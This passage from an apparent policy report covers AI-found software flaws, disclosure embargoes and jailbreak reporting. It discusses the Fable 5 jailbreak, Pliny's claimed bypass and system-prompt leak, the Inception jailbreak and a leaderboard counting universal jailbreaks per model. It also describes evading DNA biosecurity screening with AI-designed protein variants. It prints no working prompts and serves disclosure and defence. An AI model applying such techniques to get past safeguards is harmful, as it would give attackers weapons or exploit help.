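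Greg Dahlman (2026) disagreed. He distinguished a flaw that someone finds with a free model on a small desktop computer from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also thought Stanley's worry about training data was misplaced, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. He argued that abandoning embargoes would not reduce the maintainers' work, because they would have to drop what they were doing for every report, which would slow them down even more.

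The kernel developers sided with Tarreau. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because different researchers tend to report such bugs at about the same time, "often on the same day". They should not publish the reproducer (the input or program that triggers the bug) but should offer it to the maintainers privately. The public can therefore learn of the flaw without getting a ready-made way to exploit it.

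Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). He was also tired of a private list where reporters could not see what others had already reported. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle pointed out that the maintainers of several DNS servers, which help computers find websites, seemed to agree.

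None of these maintainers gave a rediscovery rate, and a run of duplicates is easier to remember than a flaw that only one person reported. Kernel code also gets far more attention than most software. The maintainers' accounts are strong evidence that popular open-source projects now have a problem with rediscovery, but weaker evidence about a hospital's scheduling system, whose code outsiders may not be able to read.

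### Can cheap models repeat the discoveries?

Tarreau and Dahlman disagreed partly about how good a model an attacker needs, and two experiments bear on this. *HoF-Bench* (2026) supports Tarreau. It tested whether ten fairly cheap models could find flaws that other AI systems had already discovered in real software, and gave credit only for identifying the exact flaw, not for pointing at the right file. Running a model four times instead of once found about 12 to 20 more flaws, and spreading the runs across different models found even more, because the models missed different flaws.

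*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three public models on six harder bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Each model had three attempts at each bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in five of its eighteen attempts, but it found only three of the six bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. So in May 2026, Dahlman was right that some flaws were much harder to rediscover than others.

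That protection may not last long. Lbath and colleagues found that within months of the leading systems, open-weight models, which anyone can download, could find and confirm flaws with similar independence. A vendor that relies on attackers having weak models has to fix the flaw before attackers get better ones.

### The patch as a disclosure

Releasing a fix also reveals something about the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed. Project Zero therefore treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if the patch isn't labelled as a security fix.

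Open-source developers often release a patch well before they warn users about the flaw. In the dataset behind *PoCEvolve* (2026), developers had patched 97.1% of flaws before public disclosure, and the median gap was 18 days. During that time, an attacker who read the code changes might understand the danger better than a user waiting for an advisory.

AI makes those changes easier to exploit. In *Aftershock* (2026), Shehada and Qian started with 152 publicly reported flaws in Linux and tested whether an AI agent could use the fixes to attack Android phones. They reproduced 38 of the flaws on Android, and the agent built working exploits for 17. A typical exploit took 14.3 hours of the agent's time and cost $321. All the models were publicly available. For these 17 flaws, the Linux fix took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones.

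The agent failed on most of the flaws, and the exploits required the attacker to already have an app running on the phone. Even so, half a year is a long time to leave a phone exposed to an attack that takes less than a day to build.

Public records do not yet show attackers moving faster. Lbath and colleagues analysed a decade of records and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Attackers may still have plenty of older flaws to use. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed and could appear in the records later.

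The evidence from Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, is more encouraging. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mosk compared large American firms in the project with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not join. The participants' disclosures more than doubled relative to the other firms', and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

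That share can fall even if attackers exploit just as many flaws as before. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,500 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, it drops to about 0.6%. Mosk found no change in the number exploited, so the safest conclusion is that the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks. The firms were also among the best equipped in the world to write patches, unlike a volunteer who maintains a library alone.

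### Embargoes that last a week, or four hours

Linux distributors, the organisations that package Linux for users, share embargoed flaws on a private list with a nominal limit of 14 days. Openwall (2026), which hosts the list, recorded 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. The monthly medians fluctuated without a steady decline. But the figures exclude flaws that researchers never sent to the list because they considered them already public, so they don't measure how many embargoes people have abandoned.

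*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), by jefftk, describes an embargo that failed in May. Hyunwoo Kim noticed that the fixes for a recent Linux flaw were insufficient. He followed the usual procedure, posting a patch publicly while telling only a closed group of security engineers why it mattered. Someone outside the group saw the patch, understood it and made the flaw public. Distributors had planned to keep the flaw, known as Dirty Frag, secret for five days after it reached their list, but they published it after about four hours.

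The outsider worked out the secret from public information, much as viewers of Shin Lim did with their recordings, so nobody in the group had to break a promise. This also points to a weakness in Tarreau's alternative to an embargo, which is to release fixes quickly with the unneeded details removed. The missing details did not stop the person who found Dirty Frag, and AI models can read thousands of patches.

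The longest embargo of the year lasted nearly 58 days, but the report it covered was not worth keeping secret. The public post that ended the embargo dismissed the report as "AI slop".

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic has to make these decisions on a much larger scale because its models find so many flaws. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were recent, so maintainers may still fix many of the others. Checking the flaws also takes time. Outside security firms had confirmed thousands, but Anthropic and its partners had not yet had the capacity to report all of them.

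While it waits to publish the details of a finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, known as a hash. Nobody can work out the finding from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, much as a mentalist's sealed envelope is meant to prove that a prediction was written before the show. A researcher can therefore establish a claim before revealing the method, unlike a magician who wants credit for an invention.

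The hashes also let outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps to its schedule. A few weeks after the list appeared, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline.

Anthropic will shorten that deadline for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out, if that comes first. Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic will also try to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending a large batch of reports.

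If the kernel developers are right about rediscovery, 30 days may still be too long. Dahlman's point about workload suggests that it may be too short, because a deadline doesn't give a maintainer more time to write patches. A volunteer who receives a critical report on 2 January might have no fix ready when the details are published on 1 February. Anthropic can reduce that risk by sending fewer reports at a time, but then it has to delay reporting flaws that someone else's model may also have found.

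## How are jailbreaks reported and published now?

When one of Anthropic's models finds a flaw in someone else's software, the maintainer gets a private report and a date on which the details will be published. People who find a flaw in an AI company's own safeguards can seldom count on a similar process. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only two of five large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave outsiders a concrete way to report a jailbreak in the summer of 2026.

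Both authors have worked on finding jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for governments. They know the channels from the reporter's side and want reporters to have more freedom and credit, and the companies might describe the channels differently.

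### Which companies accept reports

OpenAI runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting anything. The agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers. OpenAI then grades each submission against criteria the researcher can't see.

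Anthropic has a similar bounty covering the same four kinds of weapon. Participants may not reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. In computer security an embargo normally ends with a patch or a deadline, but this one ends only if Anthropic agrees to disclosure.

Anthropic has a second, much more open channel for cybersecurity. It launched the channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, when Fable 5 returned to service in July. Anyone can submit a jailbreak there without signing an NDA. The finder may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. However, Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it accepts only cyber jailbreaks that work on Fable 5.

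Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two channels better than the size of the risk does. The US government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle such reports. Another possible reason is that a working nerve gas recipe obtained through a jailbreak remains dangerous after the developer blocks the jailbreak, whereas a software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the patch. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret for good, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that somebody found a jailbreak or how long the company took to fix it.

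Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) leave jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting flaws, if they have such programmes at all. The programmes accept ordinary security problems, such as ways to steal company data or get into another user's account. Google excludes jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

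Both claims can be true. A developer may be able to block one family of jailbreaks in two weeks and still need years to build a model that resists them all. But a long repair time is a poor reason to turn away a report, because a company that can't fix a weakness soon can at least watch for people using it if someone has told the company what to look for.

The authors also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. Google also has a form for unlawful content, but warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to explain how the user got the answer, so in magicians' terms, users can report the effect but not the method. This is little help to someone reporting a universal jailbreak, because any one bad answer is only an example of what the method can produce.

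SpaceXAI directs people who want to report jailbreaks to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, and attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on his email without telling him, but people who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

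Published safety grades don't help much in deciding where to send a report. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have jailbreak bounties, although Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

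A researcher without a reporting channel may also face legal risk. Asking a model for weapons instructions breaks the developers' usage policies, even if the person is only testing the safeguards. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith, but that promise may not protect someone who reports a kind of flaw the company has excluded.

Personal contacts help researchers get attention for a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to approach people they knew on the right teams, much as an applicant to the Magic Circle needs members to vouch for her. Even FAR.AI, which has many such contacts, finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is. The developers also set their own timetable for updating the safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

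### Promising silence first

Companies have a good reason to ask for silence while they work on a fix, because a jailbreak posted on social media is available to everybody at once, including people planning violence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking so that AI models will help them design explosive devices and plan attacks.

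They object to having to stay silent after a flaw has been fixed. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has made a similar complaint about software companies. She sees no reason why people should sign away their right to speak in order to report an organisation's faults to it, especially when it may not pay them.

When the magician Paul Daniels paid for a trick he had not seen, he took the risk as the buyer. In a jailbreak bounty, the researcher takes the risk as the seller, because she promises silence before the company has looked at her jailbreak and decided what it is worth. If the company decides it is worth nothing, she has no obvious way to appeal. Users of the forum Hacker News raised this problem when OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of its model GPT-5.5. One of them worked in a related area but thought that an NDA was "a lot to ask". People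 who comment on such announcements often have a grievance, so we can't tell from the thread how many good researchers stayed away.

The NDAs are also stricter than the magicians' rule in one respect. A member of the Magic Circle may tell other magicians how a trick works, but not the public. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and submits it to one of them, can't be sure the agreement allows her to tell the other without permission. One company might fix the weakness while the other's users remain at risk.

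The agreements also do not clearly allow the people who sign them to tell a government about jailbreaks. Officials and the public therefore learn little about how many jailbreak reports the companies receive or how quickly they deal with them.

Some researchers bypass company reporting channels and post their jailbreaks on X. Others might be tempted to sell them, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher could turn to the black market if no legitimate, well-paid channel exists. But researchers who use Anthropic's paid channel must stay silent about their jailbreaks indefinitely unless the company consents to publication, and its open channel doesn't pay.

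Withholding a jailbreak protects people less when others can easily find one themselves. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 in less than six hours of testing, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

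An expert team may find a jailbreak in six hours that would take an amateur months, so keeping it secret may slow attackers down. But if a model has a hundred universal jailbreaks, an NDA covering one leaves ninety-nine others for an attacker to look for. Secrecy is more useful when jailbreaks are scarce, as they seemed to be for Fable 5. Before its release, testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

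### "Resolved"

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports out of fear of being sued. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks, because people harmed by a model could use the record to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

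OpenAI's testimony is good evidence that AI companies worry about liability, but not that this worry makes them ignore emails. Keeping quiet to avoid liability is also risky. Barton-Cooper has copies of the report he sent to SpaceXAI and of the automated reply, and a court might judge a company more harshly for ignoring a warning than for investigating it. Having too few people to answer emails would explain the silence just as well.

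Jailbreaks sometimes get the same treatment as software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a public advisory about two techniques, one of them called Inception, that worked on several companies' services. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the advisory, thanked the two people who reported the jailbreaks and noted that various affected companies had altered their services in response.

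Anthropic's fix for one jailbreak may not have lasted. In December 2026 a researcher complained in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the company had not answered his reports about a jailbreak it had called "resolved". A Greek summary, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), explains that he and collaborators at CERT had described seven jailbreaks, and that he told Anthropic about the two that worked on its model Claude. Shortly before Anthropic's IPO, he retried one of these two, Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked.

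The seven jailbreaks had got various models to produce recipes for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Anyone can find out how to make a Molotov cocktail without AI, so some of these answers probably gave little extra help. Anthropic might reasonably have decided that Inception was not worth much effort, but in that case "resolved" was the wrong word. Alternatively, the fix may have worked at first and stopped working when the company brought in a new model. Patched software normally stays patched, but AI developers replace their models every few months and have to check each time that the old jailbreaks still fail.

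### Fable 5 goes offline

In June 2026, a single jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of a model that Anthropic had released to hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's account.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to everyone with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, after doubling the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

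Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, though Anthropic does not say how.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it under export-control law to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut the models down for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the same day that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

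Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, unlocking one particular behaviour and little else. It wrote that if this were enough to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release anything new, because every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set by law.

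The first statement described the flaws as minor and previously known, and did not mention that the model had written an exploit. Anthropic disclosed the exploit in its 30 June account, along with test results that made it look less alarming. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

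Moussouris also thought the government had overreacted. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes her account of the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026). The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and getting their results took a manual process of several steps. She thought they had asked the model for ordinary defensive work. Willison agreed that repairing security bugs is one of the most important things a coding model does.

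Still, the government had some reason to be nervous. Only safeguards separated a model that anyone could use from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. When somebody got past them within three days, officials could not immediately tell whether the gap was small or the first of many. Anthropic took two weeks to review the evidence with the government and Amazon.

During those weeks Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming than before. The fix therefore made Fable 5 somewhat less useful to all its users, although according to Anthropic the technique had given attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

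On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The speed of the repair weakens Google's case for excluding jailbreaks. Anthropic blocked one reported technique almost completely in under three weeks. It did so without making the model immune to all jailbreaks, which the company says is probably impossible. But Anthropic's newest product was offline and a government was waiting. A report from an unknown researcher would not usually get that much attention.

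### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Someone who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, and who is known for jailbreaking new models, had already announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 that was unrelated to the Amazon report. Shortly after the launch, Pliny said on X that they had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

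Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken the model's safety systems. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which people can do with nearly all language models. But the classifiers that guard against the worst uses are separate from the model and still work when this happens. Anthropic also examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

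The first of those findings doesn't necessarily mean that Pliny faked anything. Fable 5 routes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, so a user could easily mistake the older model's answer for the newer one's. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not consider revealing one a cybersecurity risk.

Anthropic may well have been right about all of this, but it was judging a claim about its own product in the week of the launch. Pliny had an interest too, since a jailbreaker's reputation depends on people believing the jailbreaks are real. Readers could see Pliny's screenshots but not the usage records Anthropic had searched for signs of a successful attack. An independent expert with access to both might have settled the matter quickly.

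### Scoring a jailbreak

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is bad enough to act on, and developers had none for which to fix first. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

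Someone rating a jailbreak gives it four scores and adds them up.

- Capability gain is the draft's term for uplift.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

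A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, and raters can assign a higher one. They might do so if the model has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another that nobody has fixed yet.

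Capability gain can shrink over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been serious in December 2021 is only CJS-0 today, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

The Amazon technique would probably get the same rating. If every model Anthropic tested could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the jailbreak added no capability. Anthropic had already argued this when it objected to the government's order, so its draft unsurprisingly supports the argument. The draft may still be right, and Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is helping to write it.

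The drawback of a moving baseline is that each new jailbreak could rate as harmless while attackers as a group become steadily more dangerous. As more models learn to find difficult flaws, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability in any one of them adds less to what attackers can already do. A company can use the scale to judge whether a jailbreak of its own model has just made matters worse, but governments would need another way to measure the overall danger.

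A jailbreak's discoverability score is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, and it rises to the maximum once the technique is public. The difference may be enough to move the jailbreak up a level, so a researcher's silence can lower the rating without any change to the model.

This is a sensible measure of today's danger. An attacker can't use a technique he doesn't have, and a company with twenty jailbreaks to fix should probably start with the one that is already on X. But the low score for an unpublished technique is only right if nobody else finds it. The draft also gives the top score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public, so a simple trick that one researcher reported privately could score low or high. Linux developers have learned from duplicate reports that even when one person keeps a bug quiet, others may be finding it the same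 week.

The score could also affect how people behave. A company that wants low ratings has one more reason to bind its reporters with NDAs. A researcher whose jailbreak gets a disappointing rating could raise it by publishing the technique. Anthropic's cyber channel pays nothing, so publishing would not earn her more money, but it might get her a faster fix. One remedy would be to rate each jailbreak twice, for its severity now and for its severity if the technique became public tomorrow. The company could use the second rating to judge how much it is relying on one person to keep the technique secret.

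Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want something similar for other dangers, such as biological weapons. They have reservations about companies grading the jailbreaks, because companies like to say that their models withstood outside testing and so have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as less severe.

Anthropic has promised to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to have a team watching the main reporting channels around the clock. It will also notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. Officials would then hear about more of them, though the company would still decide which are significant.

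### Narrower promises

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. A researcher would still have to keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. After a fix, or after an agreed period if there is no fix, she could describe her work in general terms. She could tell a government at any time, and could tell other developers if her jailbreak works on their models too.

This would bring AI companies close to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but without the full technical details that software researchers usually publish eventually. For weapons jailbreaks the compromise seems reasonable. Other researchers would learn that a type of attack had worked and how long the company took to stop it, while a would-be poisoner would get neither the prompt nor the recipe. The general description could still give too much away, because a skilled reader may need only a hint, as when an outsider worked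 out the Linux flaw Dirty Frag from the patch alone.

The paper also recommends that each company publish its grading criteria in enough detail for a specialist to tell whether a jailbreak meets them. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics, so the public could see if it habitually marked jailbreaks down.

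They would like bounties to run all year and cover many kinds of harm. Some now run for only a month or two and cover a single product or type of attack, so a researcher who finds something outside that period has nowhere to send it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Google's own programme does not accept jailbreaks, but Google could still learn of one reported to another member if that member chose to share it.

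### A clearinghouse

For the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. A researcher who found a jailbreak affecting four companies' models would prove her identity and submit it once. The clearinghouse would grade it with help from outside specialists and notify all four companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the companies a reasonable time to fix the problem. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help her publish with credit and pay her from a fund the companies contribute to. It would also report how many jailbreaks it had received, how severe they were, and how long each developer took to fix them.

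The researcher in this example would no longer have to choose which company to trust or sign four incompatible agreements. A company would find it harder to leave a report unaddressed if its competitors and the government had also received it, especially after the statistics were published.

But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an attractive target for thieves and spies. Each report would also reach more people than it does now, and any of them could leak it. Deleting prompts after companies fix the flaws could reduce the danger, but they would want to keep some to train new filters. The authors suggest that the clearinghouse host shared collections for that purpose. Its dependence on the companies' money might also make it reluctant to embarrass them.

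The right length for an embargo is unclear too. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update a filter for all its users at once, without waiting for hospitals or phone makers to install anything. Three weeks might therefore be long enough for many jailbreaks, as it was for Fable 5. But nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an embargo wouldn't give anyone time to fix them. If the same jailbreak also works on models that companies can still protect, the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep it quiet until they do.

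Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an existing tool, FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws straight into CERT/CC's coordination process. Researchers no longer need a contact at the right company to get a report into that process. A group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, made the tool freely available in July 2026. But it is at an early stage, and neither its makers nor CERT/CC can compel a company to reply.

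If the complaint about Inception is correct, a company can also reply to a report without fixing the jailbreak permanently. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe would record how long a company took to fix a jailbreak, but they do not ask it to check whether the fix still worked in the next model. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* describes a similar project, which tests every new model against a catalogue of all the jailbreaks that have ever worked. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN reported that eleven of them still worked. That number doesn't show how dangerous any of the eleven were, and Anthropic judged every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor. But a clearinghouse that ran such tests could tell a researcher whether the jailbreak she reported last year had come back.

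## How can a dangerous finding be shown to some people and withheld from others?

A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak can publish her results for everyone and share the method only with people she has checked. Magicians also restrict access to their secrets, through exams, sponsors and members' libraries, but a magician usually gets to know a newcomer before telling him much. An AI researcher has to decide whether to trust strangers who fill in a form. Readers who don't get the method can't reproduce her results, so they have to decide whether to believe them.

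### Two versions of one paper

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, classifies the ways harmless-looking text can lead a language model to produce harmful output. His public version has the test procedure, the scoring rules, summary figures and cleaned-up prompts. Where a model wrote code that someone could turn into a working attack, he replaced details such as file paths and system commands with placeholders but kept the overall structure. The restricted version has the full transcripts. Peer reviewers can see them in confidence, and the companies whose models he tested can use them to fix the problems, but he doesn't authorise anyone to pass them on.

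Researchers can easily withhold the wrong part of their work. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) trained one AI model to attack others. It withheld the prompts that model wrote and the descriptions of two of the five tasks, but released everything else, and its list of releases includes the attacking model. Anyone with the hardware to run that model could have it write new prompts and would hardly need the withheld ones.

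### How a commitment works

An author could quietly change the restricted version of a paper, for example by tidying up the transcripts when a critic asks to see them a year later. Schwarz offers reviewers and the affected companies a cryptographic commitment, which would let them detect such a change. The commitment uses the same kind of hash that Anthropic publishes for software flaws it can't yet describe.

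Suppose a researcher called Maya has 200 transcripts of successful jailbreaks.

1. She puts them all in one file, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*. She keeps both secret.
2. She runs them through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The result is her commitment, *c* = H(*r*, *m*), and she prints it in the public paper.
3. A year later a government laboratory gets permission to see the transcripts, and Maya sends it *m* and *r*.
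4. The laboratory runs the same function and compares its result with the string in the paper. If Maya has changed even a comma, the two strings will differ.

Maya can't cheat by preparing two files with the same hash, because finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The random number *r* protects secrets that are easy to guess. Suppose a company wanted to commit to the name of an encryption algorithm it had found to be weak. If it hashed only the name, an outsider could hash the names of the fifty best-known algorithms in less than a second and see which one matched. Adding *r* means the outsider would have to guess the random number too.

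A commitment shows that the file hasn't changed, but the file could have been false from the start. Maya might have invented her transcripts, or made several commitments to contradictory results and planned to open only the one that turned out to be right. A dishonest mentalist could do the same by sealing several predictions and producing one envelope. Printing a single commitment beside the results it supports makes this harder. Schwarz offers his commitment only to reviewers and affected companies, so other readers would have nothing to compare his archive with if it ever became public. He could have printed the commitment in the paper with no downside.

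### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, restricted access to a much larger collection of jailbreaks. In July 2026, working with FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, they tested four companies' flagship models with 1,500 jailbreaks that combined simple techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

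| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The public report includes these results and describes the general kinds of technique, but it leaves out operational details of the jailbreaks that worked. Leading AI companies saw the full text before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The affected companies also received the complete transcripts privately. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and "established security researchers" can now request the full report through a form that requires their name, organisation and intended use.

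The results in the table suggest that knowledge of which techniques to combine needs more protection than the finished prompts, at least for Grok 4.5. On that model, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, so knowing what to combine helps an attacker a great deal. The finished prompts help less, because someone who already had the techniques and FAR.AI's software would need only about sixteen random attempts to find one that worked.

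The ranking probably helps customers and regulators more than it helps attackers. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who fail with one model could try another, and terrorists could use the leaderboard to choose it. But they could also find a weaker model by trying all four chatbots in an afternoon. Customers and regulators had no comparably easy way to learn that two of the four companies had much weaker safeguards.

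The rule on who may ask is vague because the report does not define an established security researcher or explain who decides. Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley both describe themselves as independent researchers, so they would have little to write under "organisation" on the form. If FAR.AI is strict, it will turn away some of the people who do this kind of work. If it is lenient, it might admit an impostor with convincing credentials. The form doesn't require anyone to vouch for the applicant, whereas the Magic Circle does.

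Most readers also have to trust FAR.AI's count. FAR.AI tests models for developers, including OpenAI, whose model did well. Google and SpaceXAI, whose models did badly, could dispute the results before publication, which is some protection against bias. Even people with full access would have to do more work to find out how dangerous the answers were, because FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate or would make an attacker more capable.

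### Dangerous proteins and a third-party archive

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. In a project led by Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found a weakness in this software. They reported it in the journal *Science* in October 2025, in a paper called *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

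The researchers used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, but didn't make any of them. The variants had different sequences from the originals but were likely to fold into similar shapes, so some might still have been harmful. The screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's developers before publishing and worked with them on a patch. The patched software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

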